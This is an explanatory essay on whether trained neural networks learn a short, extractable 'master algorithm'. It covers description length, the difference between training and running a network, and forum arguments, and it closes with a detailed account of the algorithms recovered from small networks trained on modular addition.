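# Is there a master algorithm inside trained neural networks?

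## The claim and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples until the network does its job well. Such networks now write prose, play chess and prove theorems, yet nobody can tell how they do it just by reading the weights. People disagree about whether the weights contain a compact method that an engineer could rewrite as an ordinary program and run with a small fraction of the computation. People have asked the same question about the brain for much longer. The answer affects how far anyone can hope to understand these systems by examining their parts, and whether today's systems contain methods for building others that need much less computation.

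In early 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI, wrote of both brains and language models, "I don't think there is like a master algorithm that these things learn". The commenter also denied that networks contain a trick that would make them "a thousand times more efficient" if extracted. The comment appears under Zack M. Davis's *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026), but it responds to a passage from the prologue to that post, which the blog post *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) reprints. In that passage, Davis imagined engineers who understand what every part of the brain does and can "write code that accomplishes the same work in pure form". The commenter thought Davis was hoping for something that does not exist.

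The comment is a lightly edited transcript of somebody talking into a phone, so it would be a mistake to rely on its exact wording. The factor of a thousand is a figure of speech, not a measurement. In a later reply, the commenter also allowed that researchers can come to understand individual phenomena inside a network, so the commenter is denying a master algorithm, not every algorithm. The commenter accepts one short, clean description of what is going on, "gradient search over an architecture that implements a predictive objective". How much the commenter concedes by accepting it depends on the difference between training a network and running it.

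### Training and running

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after an adjustment such as replacing a negative number with zero. A language model is a large network that works on text. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

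During training, a program runs the network on existing text and compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the prediction, and shifts each weight slightly in the better direction. This method is called gradient descent, and the program repeats it over trillions of tokens. Developers usually add further training on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers, which also works by shifting weights. When a customer later uses the model, the weights stay fixed. The network processes the question layer by layer to produce a token, then repeats the calculation with that token added to the text.

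### Three meanings of "the algorithm"

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that sets the weights. It consists of gradient descent on a prediction error, together with the layout of the network, and a competent programmer can write it down in a few pages. The *learned algorithm* is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out when the network runs, which no programmer wrote. *Stored knowledge* is the material the learned algorithm uses, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or that the past tense of "go" is "went".

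A child who learns to add in columns has all three. Practice and correction serve as the learning algorithm. The child learns a procedure, which is to add the digits in a column, write down the units and carry the ten. The stored knowledge is a table of a hundred single-digit sums, such as 7 + 5 = 12, which the child knows by heart. The procedure and the table can be separated, since a teacher could print the table on a card for a pupil who knows only how to carry. In a network, the same weights hold both the procedure and the facts, and some of what they hold may be a mixture of the two, like a spelling rule with forty exceptions.

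The commenter agrees that the learning algorithm is compact but denies that the learned algorithm is, viewing it instead as a huge library of particular behaviours with the knowledge worked into it. Pointing out that gradient descent is simple and general therefore doesn't answer the commenter. Likewise, pointing to the mass of facts in a language model doesn't refute Davis, since a short procedure might put those facts to use.

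### Three kinds of efficiency

"More efficient" is just as vague, because a better system could save computation per answer, computation for training, or data. A language model that uses all of its N weights on every token needs roughly 2N arithmetic operations to produce one token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Training on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, because working out the corrections takes about twice as much computation as running the network forward. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, that comes to 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token of an answer and 6 × 10²⁴ for training.

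Suppose somebody extracts the learned algorithm from a trained network and rebuilds it as a program that answers with a thousandth of the computation, or 2 × 10⁸ operations per token. Running the program would take much less computation, but training the original network would already have taken 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A better learning algorithm might instead reach the same ability from 10 billion tokens. If it had to process each token a thousand times, it would save data but no computation. People who look to the brain for a better algorithm often have data in mind, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs.

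Reducing the computation a network needs is also weak evidence that anyone has found an algorithm. Engineers routinely do this without needing to know what procedure the network carries out, either by training a small network to imitate a large one (distillation) or by deleting weights that contribute little (pruning).

### When a network implements an algorithm

Suppose a network adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 without error. It might carry digits, as children are taught to, or it might look up each sum in a stored table of all 10,000. It would give the same answers either way, so we can't tell from the answers alone which algorithm it uses.

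To show that a network carries when it adds, a researcher has to match the steps of the procedure to states inside the network. Some pattern of activity must appear whenever the units digits add up to ten or more, and only then. The pattern must also cause the network to add the carry. To test this directly, the researcher can run the network on 27 + 45, where the carry is 1, and replace only that activity with the activity recorded during 21 + 45, where the carry is 0. A network that carries will now answer 62 instead of 72, because it leaves out the carried 1. A table of finished sums has no part that corresponds to the carry, so there is no reason to expect that tampering with it would produce this particular error. Removing a component and checking whether addition fails (ablation) is a cruder test, because it can show that the network needs the component but not what the component computes.

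Even the better test can mislead, because a researcher who may choose any matching between an algorithm's steps and a system's states, however contrived, can find almost any algorithm in almost any system. The matching therefore has to be simple and has to hold on inputs not used to find it. It will also seldom be perfect. If carrying accounts for 95 per cent of a network's answers, something else accounts for the rest and may take up a large share of the weights.

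### Four questions

Whenever somebody reports having found an algorithm in a network or a brain, it is worth asking:

1. Is the algorithm short compared with the weights?
2. Does it serve many tasks?
3. Does it come apart from the stored knowledge it uses?
4. Does rebuilding it save much, and if so, of what?

The natural measure of length is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A hundred million weights at 16 bits each take 1.6 billion bits. A program of a thousand lines, with 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, takes 320,000 bits, so it is 5,000 times shorter. The program's length must also include any table it consults. The raw number of weights exaggerates what a network contains, because pruning can often remove many of them with little loss. The program should therefore be compared with the smallest network that does the same job.

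The question about many tasks is included so that a neat routine for arithmetic isn't mistaken for a theory of intelligence. Separability can be tested by checking whether someone can change the facts without affecting the skill, or remove most of the facts and keep the skill in a much smaller system. Savings can be meaningfully compared only if the rebuilt system matches the original on the same range of inputs. The commenter's figure of a thousand need not be treated as an exact threshold. A threefold saving would not count against the claim, but a saving of several hundredfold would.

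The same object can get a yes on some of the four questions and a no on others. A pocket calculator's addition routine is short, contains no facts about the world and takes very little compute to run, but it can only add. Gradient descent is also short, works on nearly any task and has no built-in knowledge, but it saves no compute over training, because anyone who starts again from the learning algorithm has to repeat the training in full. A master algorithm of the kind the commenter rejects would need a yes on all four questions.

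### Earlier answers

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "the trick is that there is no trick," and the commenter of 2026 repeats the sentence almost word for word. In Minsky's theory, intelligence comes from a large society of simple processes that are very different from one another. He later defended this theory by pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, and that many of them take part in demonstrably different mental activities. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker similarly described the mind as a set of specialised organs of computation that natural selection had shaped.

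Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared its subsystems to organs, since removing a person's heart stops the whole system from functioning rather than making it less efficient. He blamed much of AI's record of failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence, as a unifying equation explains a range of physical phenomena.

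These writers share the commenter's conclusion, but they place the complexity in the architecture, which evolution built up over a long time and which an engineer would presumably have to design, rather than in what a simple learner picks up from data. Language models are evidence against this older view, at least as a guide to building AI. Yudkowsky counted neural networks among the standalone tools that could not substitute for intelligence, although he granted that they could learn any problem whose gradient was shallow enough for the available computing power. A general-purpose learning procedure has since achieved much more than he seems to have expected, but we can infer little from that success about whether what the networks learned is compact.

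Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, popularized the phrase "master algorithm" with his book *The Master Algorithm* (2015), which looked for a single procedure that could derive all knowledge from data. That procedure would be a learning algorithm, like the one that Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, believes the cerebral cortex runs. Domingos and the commenter could both be right. Much the same is true of Tomaso Poggio, whose draft *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) treats deep learning as a natural phenomenon that needs underlying principles, much as physics explains why the Sun produces energy. Such principles could explain why training works without giving a short account of what any particular network has learned.

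Michael Nielsen takes up the question in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He measures the brain's complexity in two ways, by its connections and by its genes. Describing the brain's 100 trillion connections with ten numbers each would take about 70 quadrillion bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. If half of those bits concern the brain, then 125 million bits separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's, about half a billion times fewer than the connections require. The DNA we share with chimpanzees may also matter, since they are clever animals, but the whole human genome of 3 billion base pairs comes to 6 billion bits, which is still about ten million times fewer.

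Nielsen infers that the genome cannot list the connections and must instead specify a broad architecture and some basic principles. This is a good argument for a fairly compact *learner*. It doesn't show that the learned algorithm is compact, because development and experience supply the rest of an adult's wiring, and the calculation doesn't establish how short a description of the result could be. Nielsen is also unconvinced by Minsky's appeal to anatomy, because many different regions could still arise from common principles, as the motions of comets and planets arise from gravity.

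He admits to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try more things and so discover more. Yet he does not believe that anyone will ever find a really short program for intelligence, meaning one of up to a thousand lines of code. He recommends searching as though such a program existed, in the hope of learning enough to write a longer one.

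## The argument over whether learned behaviour has a short description

The commenter who denies that networks learn a master algorithm argues that a complete description of what a network does must be enormous, because the network has to reproduce an enormous number of behaviours that don't follow from one another. Other people on LessWrong reply that large systems often have simple underlying principles. The exact mathematical definition of description length settles part of the disagreement.

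### Word, TeX and the starting state of the universe

The commenter's main example comes from Alan Kay, a computer scientist who helped invent the modern personal computer and who complains that commercial software is bloated. In a passage on HN Theater, a site that collects Hacker News comments about recorded talks, Kay says the complication in software can be "hundreds of times more than the complexity", and he doubts that Windows has enough content to justify 120 million lines of code. The commenter remembers a figure of 400 million lines for Windows and Microsoft Office together. Kay blames poor programming, and the commenter used to agree.

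The commenter now thinks that the length is necessary. The commenter says that Kay claims to have fit word processing and much else into 50,000 to 100,000 lines, and that TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset their papers, is about as small. But TeX is short partly because its users supply the rest of the description: they must learn its rules and write their documents to suit it. Most people hate doing this, so Microsoft wrote a program that lets them put a spreadsheet in the middle of a letter, or text in any format anywhere, as they could on paper. Microsoft had to write code for all those combinations.

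A language model is in the same position as Word, because it has to continue whatever people happen to write. The commenter therefore expects its weights to hold a huge library of behaviours, and compares the 400 million lines of code with the 400 million weights of a small language model. The match is probably a coincidence, because a typical line of code takes about twenty times as many bits as a weight. The two are equal in size only if each line can be compressed into a single weight, as the commenter assumes. OpenAI's GPT-2, the model the commenter has in mind, also came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights.

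The commenter also argues from the history of AI. Early researchers tried to write intelligence down as rules for manipulating symbols. Their programs could simplify algebra, but nobody could write rules that would let a robot use raw camera pixels to find a jug of milk in the fridge. Expert systems, which copied human specialists' decisions into large decision trees, did better at particular jobs. Anyone could read a single decision in such a tree, but not why the system made it. The commenter sees neural networks as similar, though much better at generalising. This history shows that people failed to write the rules down, but it is weaker evidence that no short rules exist.

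This argument rests on the view that the laws of physics are short, but a program that reproduced our universe would also need its starting state, which the commenter takes to be gigantic. A cosmologist might object that the early universe was almost uniform and that much of today's detail comes from chance events since then. A predictor needs that detail either way, because nobody can derive the capital of France from the laws of physics. The comparison with gravity in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* has the same limitation. Newton's law fits on one line, but an astronomer predicting tonight's sky also needs the position and velocity of each planet and comet.

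Davis accepts something like this for human values, which he calls specific and complicated in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*. He thinks corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its creator change its preferences, might instead follow from general principles, without "lots of incompressible information" about the creator's psychology. So Davis and the commenter agree that a mind contains a lot of information that has no short description, but they disagree about the machinery that uses it.

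### Two replies from the thread

One reader used the example of Word to argue the opposite. Microsoft could write Word, the reader said, only because the same few abstractions recur throughout it, such as parsers, which work out the structure of a text, and ropes, which store a long document as a tree of short strings so that inserting a word doesn't mean moving everything after it. A programmer who understands these can change almost any part of Word after looking up some local trivia. That is a good point about understanding, but the program still isn't short, because it has to contain the trivia. The reader also admitted that nobody can build a large language model by hand or explain an arbitrary piece of one. Programmers divide their code into parts so that colleagues can follow it, but nothing in gradient descent requires a network to be organised that way.

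Another reader pointed to clean mathematical structure inside networks. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, so that moving three days ahead means turning three-sevenths of the way round. The reader conceded that the rest of the network still looked like a mess, but thought this was because we don't understand it well enough. The commenter answered that the network itself might be a mess. Perhaps its organising principle can't be stated in fewer than 500 million parameters, in which case nobody will ever be able to explain it in English.

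### Counting descriptions

In the strictest sense, an object's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The choice of programming language matters little for long objects, because adding a fixed-length interpreter lets a program in one language run in another.

Take addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify, so the table takes about 87,000 bits to write out. This line of Python generates all of it:

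`[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]`

The line has 51 characters, or 408 bits, which makes it more than 200 times shorter than the table.

A table of the same size filled with random numbers almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 113^12,769 possible tables, or about 2^87,087. A program is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2^n strings shorter than n bits. Each program prints at most one table, so programs more than 100 bits shorter than the table can print fewer than one in 2^100 (about 10^30) of the possible tables. For programs half the table's length, the fraction is below one in 2^43,000.

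This helps the commenter less than it may seem, because the tables that networks learn are not random. A network that trains on 30 per cent of the addition table and gets the rest right has reproduced about 61,000 bits that were not in its training data. No method could do that with a random table, because the known entries would give no information about the missing ones. Success on new inputs therefore proves that the material compresses to some extent, but not that it compresses very far. English spelling, for example, is far from random, and a pupil can spell many words she has never seen written down, but a complete account of it would still include thousands of exceptions.

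The two sides also differ in what they could prove. Writing a shorter program settles the matter for a particular object. But no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, and Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that it is impossible to prove from a given set of axioms that any particular object needs more than a certain number of bits to describe. For the axioms of ordinary mathematics, that limit is tiny compared with the size of a language model. The commenter's claim about a particular network therefore can't be proved, and has to rest on the failure of serious attempts to find something shorter.

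The one short description the commenter accepts is gradient search on a predictive objective. But a few pages of training code determine the weights only in combination with the training data and the random numbers from which training started. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so 10 trillion tokens take 1.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. A network of 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 × 10¹² bits, about a hundredth as much. Even compressed to 3 bits a token, the text would be nearly twenty times as long as the weights. The training procedure is a short description of how the network was produced, but once we count the data, the weights are the shorter description of what it learned. This fits the commenter's picture of simple laws and a huge starting state, where the text is the starting state.

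### Short programs can be slow

Some networks are trained without outside data. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The rules of chess, the training code and the starting value of a random-number generator are in principle a complete description of its weights, and they are far shorter than the weights. The network therefore has a short description by the strict definition. But recovering the weights from that description requires repeating the training, as with gradient descent in general.

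Perfect chess has an even shorter description, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game. A student could program this in an afternoon, but no computer could finish the search. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts by a weighted vote. Like a master algorithm, it is short, applies to anything with a computable pattern and contains no facts about the world, but no computer can carry it out. Approximations to it take exponentially longer as the programs they have to find get longer.

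Finding a shorter description may not reduce computation either, because the longer one can be just as fast. The one-line rule for adding modulo 113 takes an addition and a remainder, while the 87,000-bit table takes one lookup. A network that does the same sum takes many thousands of multiplications. Replacing it with either would avoid almost all of them, so the saving doesn't depend on finding the shorter description.

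Large savings require a program that is both short and fast, and the shortest program that runs within a given budget may be much longer than the shortest program of all. There is also a limit on what a short program can learn. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself, provided that it always finishes its calculations. His proof constructs a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor outputs. The predictor never learns this sequence, even though the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. But ordinary text isn't constructed to defeat a particular predictor, so a simple one might still do well in our world.

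### A simple product from a blind process

Some people conclude that a trained network must be a collection of special cases, because gradient descent works blindly, by small corrections, and needs vast amounts of data. An essay on LessWrong argues that this confuses the training process with its product, and that a trained network may draw inferences by fairly simple procedures.

The argument relies on circuits in the computer science sense, meaning arrangements of simple logic gates without loops. To add two binary numbers by hand, a person applies the same rule to each column in turn. A circuit needs separate gates for every column, usually five, so a circuit for thousand-digit numbers has about 5,000 gates, even though five gates and an instruction to repeat them would describe it. A language model has a similar limitation. To repeat a step while producing a token, it normally needs another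 copy of that step in another layer. The essay estimates that a large network has roughly as many parts as a circuit made by unrolling a hundred steps of a hundred-line Python script. On that estimate, a billion weights could implement a program that fits on two or three pages.

The estimate is very rough, as its author admits, but it explains why nobody can settle the question by counting weights. It also suggests an experiment. If a network stores the same step many times, some of its layers should be near-copies of one another, and an engineer should be able to replace them with a single shared layer with little loss of performance. The author also cautions that each input size may have its own efficient circuit even if no single efficient program handles every size, in which case the circuits would have no common rule to extract.

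The essay's argument is less certain when it comes to knowledge. The author accepts that an AI system needs a lot of knowledge and that a trained network mixes this knowledge with the procedures for reasoning from it. The author bets that engineers could train a store of knowledge and an inference engine side by side and keep them separate, an approach credited in the essay to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. If that bet is right, the inference engine would be simple and would not depend on large amounts of data. If the mixture is essential to deep learning's success, the author says, the thesis is probably wrong.

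Nobody has discovered a simple algorithm for intelligence by thinking about it. This counts against very simple algorithms, since people have tried many of the obvious ones, but much less against algorithms of moderate length, which a person could easily miss and gradient descent might still find. Complexity theory can't decide the matter. After decades of work, nobody has proved that any of the famous hard problems, such as finding the best route through a set of cities, needs a circuit larger than a small multiple of its input. So no theorem shows that intelligence needs a large circuit, but the lack of progress also suggests that circuits are very hard to reason about. The essay therefore recommends looking in a few networks for the parts that plan or draw inferences, rather than trying to explain whole networks.

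### Bone and steel

Another LessWrong author argued that gradient descent misses better designs because it can improve a network only by small steps. Evolution has the same limit. Steel skeletons would be stronger than bone, but animals never evolved them because having half the chemistry for making steel gives an animal no advantage. A designer can skip such useless intermediate steps, so an engineer, or an AI system that could study its own weights, might work out what a network does and rebuild it with a better design. The author's example is a small network that learned to add modulo 113 by a roundabout trigonometric method, which three machine instructions could replace. The author also expected hand-written code to outperform trained networks at searching through possible plans, and eventually at writing poems and theorems.

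A critic in the discussion agreed about arithmetic but thought it was the exception, because we know exactly how addition works and have nothing more to learn about it. Planning several steps ahead is a search, which is easy to write as a program, but the search is useful only when the person has good estimates of which steps are relevant and how each is likely to turn out. Those estimates come from large networks, and the critic doubted that anything would shrink the networks much further than distillation does. The critic added that a network can keep improving with more examples, but loses that ability when someone turns it into fixed code.

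The point about learning is weaker for language models, whose weights stay fixed while customers use them. A rebuilt version would lose nothing until a developer tried to train it further and couldn't. The loss would be serious for a brain, which learns all the time. The author replied that the argument was about learned algorithms and that better learning algorithms might exist too. That possibility is no reason to expect that anyone can find steel inside a trained network. The author also observed that a network is a mathematical function, which a polynomial could approximate. That wouldn't help, because the polynomial for a large network would typically have far more terms than the network has weights.

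Neither writer could say how much of thinking resembles addition and how much resembles the estimates that guide a search. Board games are a good place to find out, because programmers can write the search separately from the evaluation of positions and compare their sizes.

### Training as a search for programs

A more ambitious view is that training works because it searches for programs. On this view, gradient descent does something similar to Solomonoff induction, but with a practical amount of computation. It finds fairly simple programs that explain the data without trying them one at a time. One advocate says the idea is common at leading AI laboratories but rarely written down in full. A program here consists of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that restriction, a single piece could take the whole input and just be a lookup table.

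Approximation theory indirectly supports the idea that learned behaviour has a short description. Under mild conditions, a method that can approximate every function of d variables to within an error ε needs a number of adjustable parameters that grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/r), where r measures how smooth the functions are. With d = 100, r = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁵⁰, leaving aside constant factors. A photograph has far more than 100 pixels, but networks classify photographs with a few million weights. The functions they learn must therefore be very unusual. If those functions consist of simple pieces, this would explain the networks' success, because a network of modest size can imitate any small circuit of logic gates.

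Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found such pieces when they traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A unit that responds to dogs' heads takes its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also reuses its parts, so the same edge detectors help it recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

This is good evidence that networks contain programs, but little evidence about how long those programs are. Microsoft Word is also a program built from simple pieces, many of them shared, and it is the commenter's own example of something nobody can describe briefly. Training could be a search for programs and still produce one that, like Word, can't be described briefly.

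The hypothesis therefore also depends on its second claim, that training prefers *short* programs. The best example is again the network that adds modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples, then switched to a general rule even though it had almost no errors left to correct. This shows a preference for the simpler solution in one small network, under training conditions that heavily penalised large weights. Advocates admit that such clean results are rare. They suggest that researchers are looking at the wrong level, like someone who tests a games console's transistors one by one and finds nothing that corresponds to a game. They may be right, but the same explanation could excuse any failure to find a program. Researchers would have to find short programs in larger networks to show that the addition network is typical.

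### Fixed structure and learned content

Davis's hope would be easiest to fulfil if training only filled a fixed structure with content. An engineer could then understand the structure and leave the content in a database. A simple theorem prover, for example, starts from a list of axioms, applies fixed rules of deduction and adds each new theorem to its list.

One LessWrong writer doubts that such a system could do impressive mathematics and remain understandable. The writer argues that if the system is as simple as it looks, proving an ordinary textbook theorem would take more computation than a galaxy could provide. If it does succeed, the writer argues, knowing its fixed structure is not enough to understand how it works, just as knowing the laws and starting state of a universe is not enough to understand the creatures that evolve in it.

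The writer doesn't prove this, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. Besides theorems, mathematicians learn methods, such as proof by induction, and concepts that change which steps they think of trying. Once learned, these become part of the procedure they use to solve problems. By contrast, a pupil adding in columns can look up single-digit sums on a card, because the card never alters the procedure. If most learning does alter the procedure, the part that stays fixed may have a short description but explain very little of what the system can do.

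Someone who believes in a short algorithm for intelligence can accept this and still expect the end result to be unreadable. The algorithm would start out short, revise itself as it learned, and end up looking like noise. A perfectly compressed file has no patterns left, since any pattern would allow further compression. A network that packed its knowledge very efficiently would be hard to read for the same reason.

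### What experiments can decide

The counting argument and the gap between short and fast are mathematical, so no experiment will change them. Nobody in these discussions denies that the world contains many facts that don't follow from one another. The remaining premises are empirical, and the most important is the commenter's claim that knowledge and procedure are too entangled to separate. Separating them would refute that claim, but if removing a model's facts also reduced its general abilities, that would weaken the case for a simple inference engine.

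Researchers can also test the preference for short programs by looking inside trained networks. A language model that does arithmetic, for example, might use one rule for all sums or many heuristics that each cover some of them. Researchers can look for procedures that work on many unrelated tasks too, as a general method of inference would have to.

If the claim about bone and steel is right, people who understand a network should be able to rebuild it at a small fraction of the cost, even for skills well beyond arithmetic. The rebuilt system would have to be cheaper than a distilled or pruned version of the network, not just the original. Past efficiency gains in training offer another kind of evidence. If networks contained a method that would make AI far cheaper, some of the large gains so far might have come from studying trained networks, and historians of the field can check whether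 any did.

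## Modular addition, a small network whose algorithm was recovered

The best-understood algorithm in any trained network is probably one for adding two numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and then worked out how it gets its answers.

The network is a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It receives three tokens (the numbers a and b and an equals sign) and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It turns each number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention layer then combines information about a and b at the equals sign, in proportions that can depend on the inputs, and a layer of 512 simple units processes the result. A network with these dimensions has roughly 226,000 weights.

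The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It went through the training sums 40,000 times, with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had only memorised answers. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

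### The recovered method

The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 at evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face but in a different order. At frequency k, adding one to a number moves it k places round the circle. The number a therefore sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its embedding contains the coordinates of that point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network uses five of these circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

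On each circle it then finds the point for a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it compares that point with the point for every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This cosine is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up the five cosines for each c and outputs the c with the highest total. It never has to subtract 113, because moving 113 places round a circle leads back to the start.

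### Working out 57 + 92

The ordinary sum of 57 and 92 is 149, which is 36 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, the number 57 is 14 × 57 = 798 places round, which is seven full turns (791 places) plus 7 places, or 22.3 degrees. In the same way, 92 ends up 45 places round, at 143.4 degrees. The first identity gives 0.9252 × (−0.8024) − 0.3795 × 0.5967 = −0.969, and the second gives 0.248. These are the coordinates of the point 52 places round. The number 36 is at that same point, since 14 × 36 = 504 is four full turns plus 52 places, so it scores exactly 1.

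The numbers 28 and 44 sit right next to 36 on this circle, and each scores 0.998. Exact arithmetic could still pick out 36, because 113 is prime and no two numbers share a point. But the network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities depends on the difference between their scores. To make 36 a hundred times as likely as 44, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which weight decay discourages, and a slight error in the cosines could still change the answer.

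Several circles solve this problem, because numbers that are neighbours on one are usually far apart on another. These are the scores for the right answer and two of its rivals:

| Frequency k | c = 36 | c = 44 | c = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

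With two circles, 52 would still score almost as high as 36, at 1.96 against 2. With all five, 52 and its mirror image, 20, still have the highest scores after 36, but they score only 2.59 against 5. Doubling the scores is now enough to make 36 a hundred times as likely as either. The table weights the five circles equally, but the network does so only roughly.

### Evidence that the network works this way

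The embeddings show the pattern most directly. Any assignment of values to the numbers from 0 to 112 can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves at 56 possible frequencies. In the trained embeddings, only six frequencies have appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The weights that turn the outputs of the 512 units into scores for the answers consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured the combinations of unit outputs that these weights use, and found that the quantities predicted by the identities, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in them.

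The researchers also used ablation to check that the network depends on this pattern. They measured the effect on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten directions in the units' activity that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

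The improvement suggests that whatever else the network computes is mostly noise left over from training. The match is less exact for individual units. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency described 433 of the 512 units well. Replacing those 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged, but the other 79 units were not replaced.

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could trace how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its performance on the training sums depended increasingly on them, although it still failed on new sums. The memorised answers faded over the next few thousand passes, and accuracy on new sums jumped only then. The network therefore had a general method well before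 its test results improved. Weight decay appears to drive the change, because the trigonometric method gets the sums right with smaller weights than memorising them requires. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never made the jump.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities require the network to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because its proportions depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that it could only add the two embeddings. Both kinds learned the task.

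They concluded that the networks with ordinary attention add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this the Clock algorithm. Those with fixed attention instead average the two points on the circle. In the example above, the points for 57 and 92 are at 22.3 and 143.4 degrees, so their midpoint lies at an angle of 82.8 degrees, half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The researchers called this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. It uses absolute values rather than multiplication, and units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values.

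The Pizza algorithm is prone to errors when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The researchers found these errors in a fixed-attention network. When they left it with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its results did not depend on the difference in this way. Gradually strengthening the attention moved networks from one algorithm to the other, and some seemed to combine both.

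Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. The share was 6 to 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. In some networks that failed the test, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study. If a task this simple has several solutions, an algorithm recovered from one network may not be the one another network uses.

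### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the variety is superficial. It compares what networks learn to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a small set, and the answer is the only number in both sets.

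This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime. But each circle still narrows the answer to a set of neighbours. In the worked example, the circle with k = 14 leaves 36, 28, 44 and a few others as likely answers, and the circle with k = 35 then rules out 28 and 44. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and say that every network they examined, whether Clock, Pizza or a plain network without attention, combines several of them. They measured individual units rather than relying on the shape of the embeddings, and found that nearly all the first-layer units followed simple waves.

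They also proved roughly how many circles are enough for a comfortable margin. If the frequencies are chosen at random, this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer will lead every other by a tenth of the maximum score for a modulus of 113. For 113², or 12,769, eight are enough. The trained networks followed the same logarithmic trend.

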